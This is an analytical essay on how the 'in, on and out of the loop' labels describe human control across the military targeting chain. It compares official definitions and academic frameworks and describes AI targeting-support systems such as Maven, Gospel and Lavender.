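# Human control across the targeting chain: which loop is the person in?

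## The targeting chain and the three loop labels

The targeting chain, which soldiers also call the kill chain, is the sequence of steps an armed force follows to attack a target: searching for it, establishing what and where it is, choosing a weapon, striking, and checking the result. Machines now do a growing part of this work, and people usually describe the remaining human role by saying that a human is "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". These phrases appear in news reports, official statements and the talks on autonomous weapons that governments have held in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Speakers normally apply them to a whole weapon, but a weapon can take part in several steps of the chain, and a person may decide at one step and not at the next.

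### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

The targeting chain usually has six steps, abbreviated as F2T2EA. *What is the kill chain*, by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, defines each in one line. For example, suppose an army wants to destroy a mobile missile launcher, a heavy truck that carries a ballistic missile. Its crew hides it under trees or in sheds, drives it out to fire and then drives it away.

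Finding starts with an instruction about where to look and what for, and with whatever sensors cover the area, such as drones, satellites, radar or a patrol with binoculars. A person or a program then has to decide what in the sensor data deserves attention. Here a drone's camera passes over a wood, and an analyst or a recognition program picks out a long vehicle at the edge of the trees. The result is only a candidate target with a rough position.

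Fixing turns the candidate into an identified object at a known place. The Ukrainian ministry describes it as determining precise coordinates and confirming the object's status. For the long vehicle, that means taking a second look, perhaps with a different sensor, and judging whether it is a launcher, a fuel tanker or a decoy. A mistake in fixing carries through the later steps unless somebody looks again before the strike.

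Tracking follows the object as it moves, turning position reports into a continuous track. This step also involves deciding, for example, whether the truck leaving a tunnel is the one that went in a few minutes earlier. If nobody can tell, the search starts over.

The fourth step, "target", shares its name with the whole process. In the ministry's account, it means selecting the means of engagement, whether kinetic (a bomb or shell) or non-kinetic (such as jamming). The choice depends on the tracked launcher, the weapons within reach and the rules that bind the force. The result is an assignment, such as an aircraft with a guided bomb, ten minutes away. Someone also has to decide whether to attack at all, given the farmhouse two hundred metres from the road. That decision does not appear in any of the ministry's six lines. The ministry says separately that the final decision to engage stays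 with a human, which presumably places it between choosing the weapon and releasing it.

Engaging means using the weapon against the target at those coordinates. The moment of release still has to be decided at this stage, as does every course correction between release and impact if the weapon is guided. A bomb with its own seeker makes those corrections itself.

Assessment relies on what the sensors show after the strike. If the pictures show a burnt-out truck, the chain ends. If they show a crater beside an empty road, the commander has to decide whether to strike again, and the search for the launcher restarts.

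Speed is a major reason for putting machines into this sequence. The ministry points out that the sooner a strike follows detection, the less chance the enemy has to move or hide, and that one broken link is enough to stop the attack. Coordinating a fire mission by hand, from an observer's first sighting to the opening of fire, could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer, which can be enough time for a launcher crew to leave.

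The six-verb form probably comes from the US Air Force of the 1990s, but the practice of dividing an engagement between people and machines is much older. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes SAGE, an American air-defence network of the late 1950s. Its computers merged radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences were within range, and the operators then ordered the attack. Later the network could send updates to the shooters with no person in between. Work uses "kill chain" for any such sequence of actions that ends in an attack.

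Other versions of the chain differ mainly in how they divide it into steps. The NATO variant, F2T2E2A, has seven steps. The extra E stands for "exploit", which means gathering intelligence from what the strike uncovers.

### The planning cycle around the chain

Before the chain in the example begins, with a drone over a wood, somebody has already decided that missile launchers are worth attacking and that this wood is worth sending a drone to. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, explains that armed forces use "targeting" to mean a process that starts well before any use of force, while laypeople take it to mean the final blow.

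NATO organises targeting as a cycle of six phases. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes each phase. Ekelhof, a legal researcher, attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty military practitioners, so her account draws on practice as well as the manual.

Before the cycle starts, the North Atlantic Council, where member states are represented, has to decide that military intervention is necessary. It sets the political aims and approves broad "target sets", which might include air defences or ballistic missiles. In phase 1, the joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns those aims into military objectives and tasks.

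Phase 2 is target development. Analysts study the enemy's missile force as a system to learn which depots, roads and command posts it cannot do without. This study alone can take many months. Other staff check that the intelligence is correct, then check each proposed target against the commander's objectives, the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Targets that pass these checks go before a board, where the commander approves, rejects or suspends them. The result is a list of targets in order of priority.

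Phase 3 consists of matching weapons to the targets on the list and estimating collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians, civilian property or the environment. In phase 4, the commander gives final approval and assigns each target to the air, land, maritime or special operations forces. In phase 5, the units that will carry out the attack repeat much of the earlier planning in finer detail and then execute the mission. Ekelhof equates F2T2EA with this execution. Phase 6 is an assessment of whether the operation worked and whether it was lawful, and the results feed back into phase 1. The phases are sequential on paper, but Ekelhof notes that in practice they overlap and run in both directions.

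All six steps of the kill chain therefore fit inside part of one phase. The debate about autonomous weapons concentrates on that phase, but Ekelhof disputes this emphasis because, in her view, much of the target selection happens during planning.

Doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting, in which staff research, check and approve targets before a mission, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late for that. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sets out the distinction from NATO's doctrine. A missile depot suits the full procedure because it stays in place, but a launcher that changes its hiding place every few hours often has to be targeted dynamically. The launcher may be one that planners knew about but could not locate, one that they had identified but left out of the plan, or one that nobody expected. In dynamic targeting, commanders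 apply the same kinds of criteria as in deliberate targeting, but less formally and in much less time. US joint doctrine accepts that staff may not describe dynamic targets in the same detail.

Dynamic targeting is a process, not a type of sortie, as the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) highlights in its notice of the service's revised targeting doctrine. A crew sent to attack a depot can end up attacking a launcher instead.

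Sari ties the six-step find-fix-track sequence to dynamic targeting, whereas Ekelhof treats it as the execution part of phase 5 for all targeting. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because planned strikes need these steps too. A crew sent to strike a depot still has to find it on the day and, under NATO doctrine, obtain positive identification, which confirms that it is the target on the list. For that crew, the six steps come at the end of a long process. For a launcher that appeared an hour ago, nearly everything has to happen within those steps, including identification, the legal check, the choice of weapon and approval. The person approving the launcher strike may therefore have only a few minutes of video to go on, rather than the weeks of checking by other people that support approval of the depot strike.

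### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, define the three labels by what a person can do while that cycle runs:

- Human in the loop: the machine performs a function for a time, then stops and waits for a person's input before it continues.
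- Human on the loop: the machine can perform the function entirely on its own, but a person monitors it and can intervene.
- Human out of the loop: the machine performs the function entirely on its own, and people cannot intervene.

People also call these arrangements semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and fully autonomous.

The loop labels describe human control, which Scharre and Horowitz treat as a separate dimension of autonomy from the machine's complexity and the task it performs. In their example, a land mine and a toaster both work by very simple switches, and both have the human out of the loop once somebody has set them going, so the difference in danger comes entirely from the task. They conclude that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the function it performs on its own.

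For weapons, the function Scharre and Horowitz choose is selecting and engaging specific targets. A specific target is a particular launcher at the edge of a wood, whereas a target category is any launcher of that type. If an operator watches a drone's video, chooses a truck and fires a homing missile at it, the human is in the loop by their test, even if nobody can recall the missile in flight, because a person chose that truck. They classify guided weapons in general this way, going back to the German acoustic torpedo of the Second World War, which steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller.

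Weapons with a human on the loop are mostly defences, such as the American Patriot and Aegis systems, against incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. In their automatic modes they select individual threats and fire on them according to rules that people wrote beforehand, because a crew approving each shot would be too slow. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such systems. They concede that an engagement can be over so quickly that the supervisor cannot prevent a mistaken one and can only stop the system from going on to the next.

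The launcher hunt provides a real example of a weapon designed to operate with the human out of the loop. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, to attack missile launchers that hid, fired and moved. According to Work, it could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy any target whose signature matched one in its library. The person who launched it would not have known which truck it would hit. The tests succeeded, but Pentagon leaders never fielded the weapon, because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer flights. The Israeli Harpy, which searches a wide area for enemy radars, did enter service.

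Work distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by the order of target selection and activation. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it. In both cases, a person makes a decision close to the start by activating the weapon, which can then proceed without further input. The cases differ in how much that person knew about what the weapon would strike.

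### The American definitions

The best-known official definitions use the same contrast. They come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a November 2012 directive of the same name. Sari quotes both from the 2023 text. An autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, can both select targets and engage them "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only single targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has already chosen.

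The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced when it came out, had "a human operator" where the 2023 definition has "an operator". The change makes little difference because the 2023 text defines an operator as a person.

The wording may have changed again since 2023, but this is unconfirmed. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending and called for tighter definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, made the far-reaching proposal that software which selects targets and directs weapons should itself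 count as an autonomous weapon system.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, equates the directive's autonomous weapons with "out of the loop", supervised ones with "on the loop" and semi-autonomous ones with "in the loop". The fit is not exact. The crew of a Patriot battery in automatic mode can interrupt it, but the battery also selects and engages targets without further intervention. For this reason, Work counts human-supervised systems as one type of autonomous weapon, alongside search weapons such as LOCAAS. On that reading, the directive's main distinction is between "in the loop" and the other two labels, and it depends on whether a person picked the specific target or group of targets.

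The directive does not require a person to do so. Under the Pentagon's rule, weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Work stresses that this mandates neither a human in the loop nor a human on it, and that senior officials approve or reject novel uses of autonomy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written while the 2012 version was in force, observed that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

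Yet in June 2026 a Defense Department official cited the same directive for the view that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS. The directive does not require a person to be in the loop in the sense of picking the specific target. If the official meant only that a person activates the weapon, the statement would be true of LOCAAS and of most land mines.

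If LOCAAS had been used in war, somebody would first have decided that launchers were worth destroying. Others would have put the launcher's signature into the weapon's library, another person might have drawn its search area, and another would have launched it, but nobody would have chosen the particular truck it attacked. "In the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" each describe a person's control over a single decision, and the chain from the first search to the last photograph contains many. The dispute is over which of those decisions should determine whether a weapon counts as autonomous.

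## How one weapon can contain several loops

The AMRAAM, or advanced medium-range air-to-air missile, entered service in 1991. Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer and philosopher, uses it to show why it matters where a speaker draws the loop. His essay *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Systems Is Necessary?* (Providence, November 2024) describes a fighter pilot who picks up an aircraft on radar as a "track" and establishes that it is hostile. The pilot releases the missile, which flies to a predetermined volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and calculates the best course to intercept it.

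The same missile on the same flight can correctly be described as having a human in the loop or not, depending on which loop is meant. No human is in the loop that steers the missile, because nobody approves its turns. A wider loop that includes the pilot's decision to attack that track and release the weapon does have a human in it.

Scharre and Horowitz's more detailed account of this kind of engagement adds another loop before the release. Beyond visual range, the pilot cannot see the target. A computer identifies potential targets, typically from radar, and the pilot judges them by altitude, airspeed, the general situation and the aircraft's response to an electronic friend-or-foe signal. Some missiles lock on to the chosen aircraft before launch. Others launch without data about that aircraft, fly to a point and then search for anything that fits their parameters. For these, the pilot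 must arrange the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

Scharre and Horowitz still consider the human to be in the loop here because the pilot chose the specific target. Chapa objects to speakers who use the label "in the loop" without saying which function they mean.

*What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a defence training card produced with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, repeats his AMRAAM example and offers six labels instead of three, adding "over", "beside" and "after" the loop. The extra labels still leave it unclear how to describe the missile. The card defines "in the loop" as requiring human input at every stage, a test the AMRAAM fails once it is released, but also allows the term if the loop is the pilot's decision to launch.

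### Three meanings of "autonomous"

The word "autonomous" is similarly ambiguous, because it can refer to human control, the machine's complexity or the task, three dimensions that Scharre and Horowitz treat separately. The terms for complexity also have no clear boundaries between them. People tend to call a tripwire "automatic" and a programmable thermostat "automated", and some reserve "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody can predict directly from the code.

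Each dimension can change without the others. Suppose engineers give an air-to-air missile a better processor so that it can tell an aircraft from a decoy. The missile is now more complex, but the pilot's role has not changed. If they add a radio link through which the pilot can call the missile off, the command relationship changes, but the missile is hardly more complex. If they instead let the missile circle for an hour and attack any aircraft that turns up, it has taken over a different decision, possibly with the same processor.

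Scharre and Horowitz, who require the task to be named, list about ten tasks within a single engagement, including cueing targets, aiming, timing the shot and detonating the warhead. A machine may do some of these while a person does the rest. Scharre and Horowitz also stopped trying to place machines on a single scale. Writers often propose "levels of autonomy", but the levels rarely match from one writer to the next, and in 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, rejected the idea of levels.

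### 729 allocations and three labels

A single label for a weapon leaves out how the person's role can differ across the six steps of the chain. A step allocation records whether a person is in, on or out of the loop at each step. With three options for each of six steps, there are 3^6 = 729 possible allocations, so each of the three labels covers an average of 243.

Identifying one of 729 equally likely allocations takes log₂ 729, or about 9.5 bits (a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question). One of three labels supplies at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, exactly a sixth as much. A label for a whole weapon can therefore convey no more information than stating the mode at one of the six steps, and it conveys less if the listener does not know how the speaker chose it.

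These figures illustrate the scale of the problem and are not a count of existing weapons. Many of the 729 allocations make no military sense, such as one in which a missile finds and chooses its own target but a person has to approve every course correction. Real systems probably fall into far fewer patterns.

In another respect, 729 is too low. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the "find" step alone can include gathering data, assessing it and flagging objects as hostile, and a machine might do any or all of these. If each of the six steps had just two parts, there would be 3^12 = 531,441 allocations. According to the British training card, the allocation can also change during an operation, so a list made at take-off may be wrong an hour later.

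### Four rules for one weapon

Reducing a list of six modes to a single label requires a rule, and people seldom say which rule they are using. An invented weapon system shows how much the rule matters. Its software finds, fixes and tracks a vehicle without supervision. A person then reviews the result and approves the attack. The missile homes in on the vehicle by itself, and nobody can recall it. Afterwards, software examines the pictures and judges whether the missile hit. In the order of the chain, the six modes are out, out, out, in, out, out.

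This assumes that a step counts as "out" if nobody can intervene while the machine performs it, even if somebody examines the result later. At least four rules for deriving the label seem reasonable:

- **Any unsupervised step counts.** The weapon takes the label of its least controlled step. Five steps run without a person, so the weapon is "out of the loop".
- **The last human gate before force counts.** The label comes from the last point before impact at which a person could stop the attack. That point is the approval, so the weapon is "in the loop".
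- **Only the engage step counts.** The missile homes alone, so the weapon is "out of the loop".
- **The majority of steps counts.** The label is whichever mode covers more than half of the steps. Five of the six are "out", so the weapon is too.

A manufacturer and a critic can disagree about whether a human is in the loop without either misstating a fact about the weapon. The manufacturer can tell a parliament that a human is in the loop if it judges by the last gate, while a critic who uses any of the other rules can say that no human is.

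Now suppose the manufacturer adds an abort link, so that the operator can watch the missile's approach and call it off. Some real munitions allow this kind of control. Scharre and Horowitz mention the Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile, which a crew can redirect in flight to another target through a communications link. In the invented system, the abort link changes the engage step from "out" to "on" and leaves the other five steps unchanged.

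| Rule | Without an abort link | With an abort link |
|---|---|---|
| Any unsupervised step counts | Out | Out |
| Last human gate before force counts | In | On |
| Only the engage step counts | Out | On |
| Majority of steps counts | Out | Out |

The operator now has more control, because the attack still needs approval and the operator can cancel it after approving it. The label improves only under the engage-step rule. Under the last-gate rule, it changes from "in" to "on", which wrongly suggests less control, because the last chance to stop the attack is now a veto rather than an approval. Defining a gate more strictly, as a point where the machine waits for permission, would keep the weapon "in the loop", but the label would then be the same with or without the link.

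All four rules give the same result for only 20 of the 729 possible allocations, so the invented weapon is not an especially awkward case. The any-step rule classifies 665 allocations as "out of the loop", while the last-gate rule classifies only 3 that way. The majority rule gives no label to 510, because no mode covers more than half of the steps.

Published descriptions of real weapons conflict in much the same way. The American Security Project's *Hyperwar* lists the Phalanx, a US Navy system that defends ships against incoming missiles, as "on the loop". *Warfare* (2026) lists both it and Israel's Iron Dome as "out of the loop". It grants that both systems may allow human control, but considers oversight impractical because a person's ability to monitor and react is so far below the machine's. *Warfare* also uses "semi-autonomous" for "on the loop", whereas the American Security Project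 and Scharre and Horowitz use it for "in the loop". *Hyperwar* and *Warfare* differ over whether a veto still counts when there is hardly time to use it, rather than over what a Phalanx crew can do. A step allocation does not settle this either, because it records that a person can intervene but not how long the person has.

### What the labels do well

One defence of the labels is that nobody should have applied them to whole weapons. They are quite precise when a speaker says which decision they refer to. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes "in" from "on" precisely enough for an engineer to build to. If the person does nothing, the engagement stops when they are "in" the loop and proceeds when they are "on" it.

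If jamming cuts the operator off, or the operator is looking at another screen, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, but one that only allows a veto still does. In *Understanding "The Loop"*, Marra and McNeil (2012) call the distinction between pre-approval and veto "more than semantic" and cite legal scholarship on default rules suggesting that the choice of default can affect the outcome.

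Marra and McNeil, then recent Harvard Law School graduates, wrote about how governments might regulate drones, including civilian ones. They used the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), the US Air Force pilot John Boyd's summary of how fighter pilots win dogfights. They thought it too simplistic to say that humans are in or out of the loop "full stop", because a machine goes round the loop hundreds or thousands of times in one mission and each round may serve a different task. A drone might need little help to observe and orient itself but much more to decide and act.

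One proposal is to keep the loop and attach rules to particular parts of it. For example, a law could let a drone complete a loop on its own if the resulting act is only flying through empty airspace, but require human permission or allow a veto if the act involves people. It could also require longer observation before a high-risk act. Such rules are still short, and a designer can see from them where the person has to be.

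The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US policy on nuclear weapons, promises to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end their use. According to Chapa, this was the only mention of a human in the loop in the Defense Department's strategy and policy. The promise is meaningful because it specifies which decisions it covers, although the word "informing" leaves it unclear how far back towards the early-warning sensors it extends.

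Another advantage of the labels is their simplicity. An official can put "a person must approve each target" into an order or a treaty, and a soldier can remember it. A table of six modes for every weapon in every configuration would be harder to negotiate and teach. Similarly, Lundgren and Wood argue that definitions have to be acceptable to people without scientific training as well as accurate.

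However, a label tied to one decision gives no information about the others. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that data fusion, which merges reports from many sources, and intelligence analysis often explain why a force hit one target rather than another. In the invented weapon system, the person could accept or refuse only the vehicle that the software had proposed. "In the loop for approval" correctly describes that person's position, but not how the vehicle came to be on the screen. Tying the label to a decision makes it clear but incomplete, and somebody still has to argue for focusing on one decision over the rest.

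### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, proposed a finer scale. Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, recast autonomy and semi-autonomy as levels of supervisory control, a term from research on how people oversee machinery. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, presented five levels to the Geneva talks on behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers that he chaired:

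1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program provides a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a person has to approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

Sharkey considers level 1 the ideal. He would accept level 2 if the person has the time and attention to deliberate about the candidates, though he warns that a ranked list can lead people to take whatever is at the top. He rejects levels 3, 4 and 5. The machine waits for a person in all of levels 1 to 3, so the label "in the loop" covers both the level he considers ideal and one he rejects.

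Sharkey's objection to level 3 is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. He cites an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators who had only to approve the computer's recommendation were significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. At level 4, the short veto period gives the operator even less time to question the computer. His example is the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war. He also argues that letting an attack go ahead unless somebody objects undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians.

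Two systems can have the same step allocation but be at different levels. The invented weapon's software proposes one vehicle for the person to approve, which is level 3. If it offered five vehicles and let the person choose, the system would be at level 2, but its step allocation would not change.

Sharkey's scale mostly covers who picks the target, with little on tracking, homing or assessment. It also has no separate level for a weapon that needs approval and can also be called off. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) modified level 4 so that the program selects and engages targets while a supervisor can override it and abort the attack. Even in their version, the invented weapon stays at level 3 with or without its abort link, because a person has to approve the attack first.

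Amoroso and Tamburrini propose if-then rules that set the level of human control the law should require for each use of a weapon, based on circumstances such as where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks. The same weapon could therefore require different levels of control in different uses. This fits how forces use weapons better than a permanent label does, but a government could no longer give each weapon a single number for its level.

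### Describing functions instead of weapons

Another option is to describe what the machine does at each function instead of classifying the whole system. Automation researchers had this idea well before the debate about autonomous weapons. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work of a human-machine system into four classes (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out) and gave designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. A step allocation applies the same idea to the targeting chain.

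Lundgren and Wood, both philosophers, propose a modular definition of autonomous weapons. Their base definition is close to the Pentagon's: the system can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. They consider this too broad for most purposes, so they add modules as needed. One module states the level of autonomy, and another names the functions that have it, which may come from the find-fix-track sequence. Others specify details such as whether the weapon targets people or objects, whether it can move and whether it operates in a swarm.

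Lundgren and Wood's best argument for naming the functions is a comparison of two systems. In one, a person identifies a target from their own knowledge of the situation and the machine then tracks it. In the other, the machine finds the target and a person tracks it. Each system automates one step, but Lundgren and Wood judge the first "much less fraught", since a person decided what the machine should follow. If they are right, a majority rule won't work, because it treats all steps as equal. Listing who performs each step at least distinguishes the two systems.

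It is hard to decide how much detail a definition should include. Lundgren and Wood criticise a rival definition by the philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard for being long and complex in a field where simplicity is a virtue. But their own definition also becomes long when applied to a particular weapon. For the invented weapon, it would have to specify a level of autonomy in finding, fixing, tracking, homing and assessing, explain what that level means, and state the kind of target. They answer that the base definition can serve for broad principles and the longer versions for specific rules. They add that the people affected should draft the longer versions together and be open about their political aims. This would require states to agree on several definitions, when they have already argued over a single one for more than a decade.

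Taken literally, the function module also has an odd consequence. The refined definition replaces "identify, select and engage targets" with whichever functions the drafter inserts. If the drafter inserts only "assess", a missile becomes an autonomous weapon system because software examines the photographs afterwards, even if a person found the target, aimed the missile and steered it to impact. Lundgren and Wood presumably would not want that result. To rule it out, the drafter has to say which functions a weapon must perform alone to count as autonomous, and that brings the original dispute back into the definition.

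### DiNapoli's case against the loop

Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Pentagon should stop evaluating AI by the loop. He concedes that loops may be useful for describing a single, isolated and well-defined decision, but gives four reasons against using them as a standard for governing AI.

DiNapoli begins with the problem Chapa raised, that it is hard to say where the loop is. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly as "wingmen" to a human pilot, who would in effect call plays for them. Whether calling a play puts the pilot in the loop also depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. DiNapoli expects these boundaries to get harder to draw as software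 becomes more general and takes on several tasks at once.

DiNapoli also objects that the labels set no minimum for the quality of human involvement. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on counts as in the loop, just like someone who understands the inputs and can change the result. His military example is C-RAM, an American system that detects, tracks and shoots at incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but a former operator said that even this small role was reaching the limits of how fast a human can react.

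Focusing on the loop also draws attention to the system's operator and away from the people who designed and tested it. In 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The Navy's investigation blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to DiNapoli, the designers faced no known consequences. The case did not involve targeting, but an operator who approves a badly designed system's mistake could be blamed in the same way.

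His last objection comes from Chapa, who considers it the more fundamental fault. Describing a person as in, on or out of the loop starts with the machine's task and then finds a position for the person. Chapa thinks we should instead define the human's task first and then ask where a machine can help. The choice of starting point could affect design. An engineer who starts from an automated chain will look for a place to insert an approval button, while one who starts from a commander's duty to judge a target will ask what the commander needs to see and how long the judgement takes. The objection applies only partly to a step allocation. Its six steps describe an attack and could all be done by people, but its three modes still define the person's role by what the machine does.

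DiNapoli proposes to drop the loop, treat people and machines as one hybrid system, and require "meaningful human control" over it. He defines this as a human's ability to understand and shape the system's outcomes. People can exercise this control in three phases: when they design and test the system, when they operate as an integral part of it, and when they oversee it. Less involvement in one phase requires more in another. Unlike the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, this approach would also apply to software that only helps to develop or nominate targets. Unlike the loop labels, it also counts work done long before an attack as human control.

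Two of DiNapoli's phases, however, are familiar loop labels with a test of quality added. He describes human involvement in operation as roughly equivalent to "human in the loop" and oversight as "human on the loop". The design phase is new and the most contentious. He argues that C-RAM can be under meaningful human control even when it fires with nobody involved, because programmers and testers decided in advance what it would shoot at. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control while a weapon selects and attacks targets. Three of the four earlier definitions that DiNapoli compares require that a person be able to intervene, but he drops that requirement because he considers it too narrow and at odds with what states already do.

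His standard is also harder to apply than a label. To judge the invented weapon by it, an inspector would need the test records of the recognition software, evidence of what the approving officer understood about its errors, and some way to weigh good testing against a hurried approval. DiNapoli compares the standard to the "reasonable person" in negligence law, which is also vague but which courts apply all the time. However, courts see the evidence and publish their rulings, while a foreign government judging another country's missile would usually have neither the test records nor the officer's account.

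## When machines find the targets and a person approves them

In the invented weapon system, a person approved a vehicle as a target after software had found, fixed and tracked it. Real armed forces now work in much the same way, except that the software and the missile usually belong to separate systems. Officials call the software "decision support" because it proposes, ranks or describes targets but does not apply force itself. The best-known examples are the American system Maven and the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender.

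### What Maven does at each step

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones filmed more than its analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who watched drone video all day and still missed much of what it showed. Satellites make the backlog worse. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

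Maven began with the "find" step, using computer vision. People label objects in a large set of images, and a model learns which patterns of pixels go with a tank or a truck. On new video, the model draws a box around each likely object and names it. Such detectors usually also give each box a confidence score, and somebody has to choose the score below which boxes stay hidden. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but hides more real launchers. This choice, made before the analyst starts work, partly determines what the analyst will see.

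In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The analysts' higher accuracy only helps with footage that somebody watches.

Soldiers use these detections through the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir. It helps with the "fix" step by putting drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Before they had the system, analysts might carry printouts from one terminal to another, according to CSIS. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said his people had spent about 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it.

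Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came later. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that they can find patterns over time in thousands of detections, which is useful for tracking. Manson said that in the Iran war, language models were speeding up the process leading to a decision, not finding targets in imagery. The model in use was Anthropic's Claude.

At the "target" step, the program ranks the aircraft or guns that could carry out a strike. A user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack from the same screen and watch the result. The software therefore plays a part in nearly every step of the chain. People remain responsible for checking its labels, choosing the target and giving the order.

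The 2019 American raid on the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, shows how much can depend on the "find" step. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, reports that most US surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle. The strike killed two men and tore an arm off a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim.

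A human was in the loop by the usual test, because the commander decided to attack. The commander might not have faced that decision without the detection.

### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, mainly recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender recommends people. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from two investigations by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. Both relied on anonymous intelligence officers. The first, excerpted by Longreads (2023), reported that the Gospel could generate targets "almost automatically". The Israeli military says the system helps it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

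According to the officers' accounts summarised by Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list reportedly reached 37,000 names at one point. The Conversation reports that a third program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they went home.

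| System | Steps | What the software supplies | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven's detection models | Find | Boxes and labels on imagery | Whether the label is right |
| Maven Smart System | Fix, track, target | A combined map and a ranking of available weapons | What to strike, with what and when |
| Gospel | Find, fix | Recommended buildings and equipment | Whether to pass the target on for attack |
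| Lavender | Find, fix | A score for each person and a list of suspects | Whether to accept the person as a target |
| Where's Daddy? | Track | An alert that a listed person is home | Whether to attack the home |

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this picture of Lavender. They call it a database for cross-referencing intelligence and deny that it is a list of people approved for attack. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, they say their rules require analysts to "conduct independent examinations" of each target. The IDF had earlier acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to the same page.

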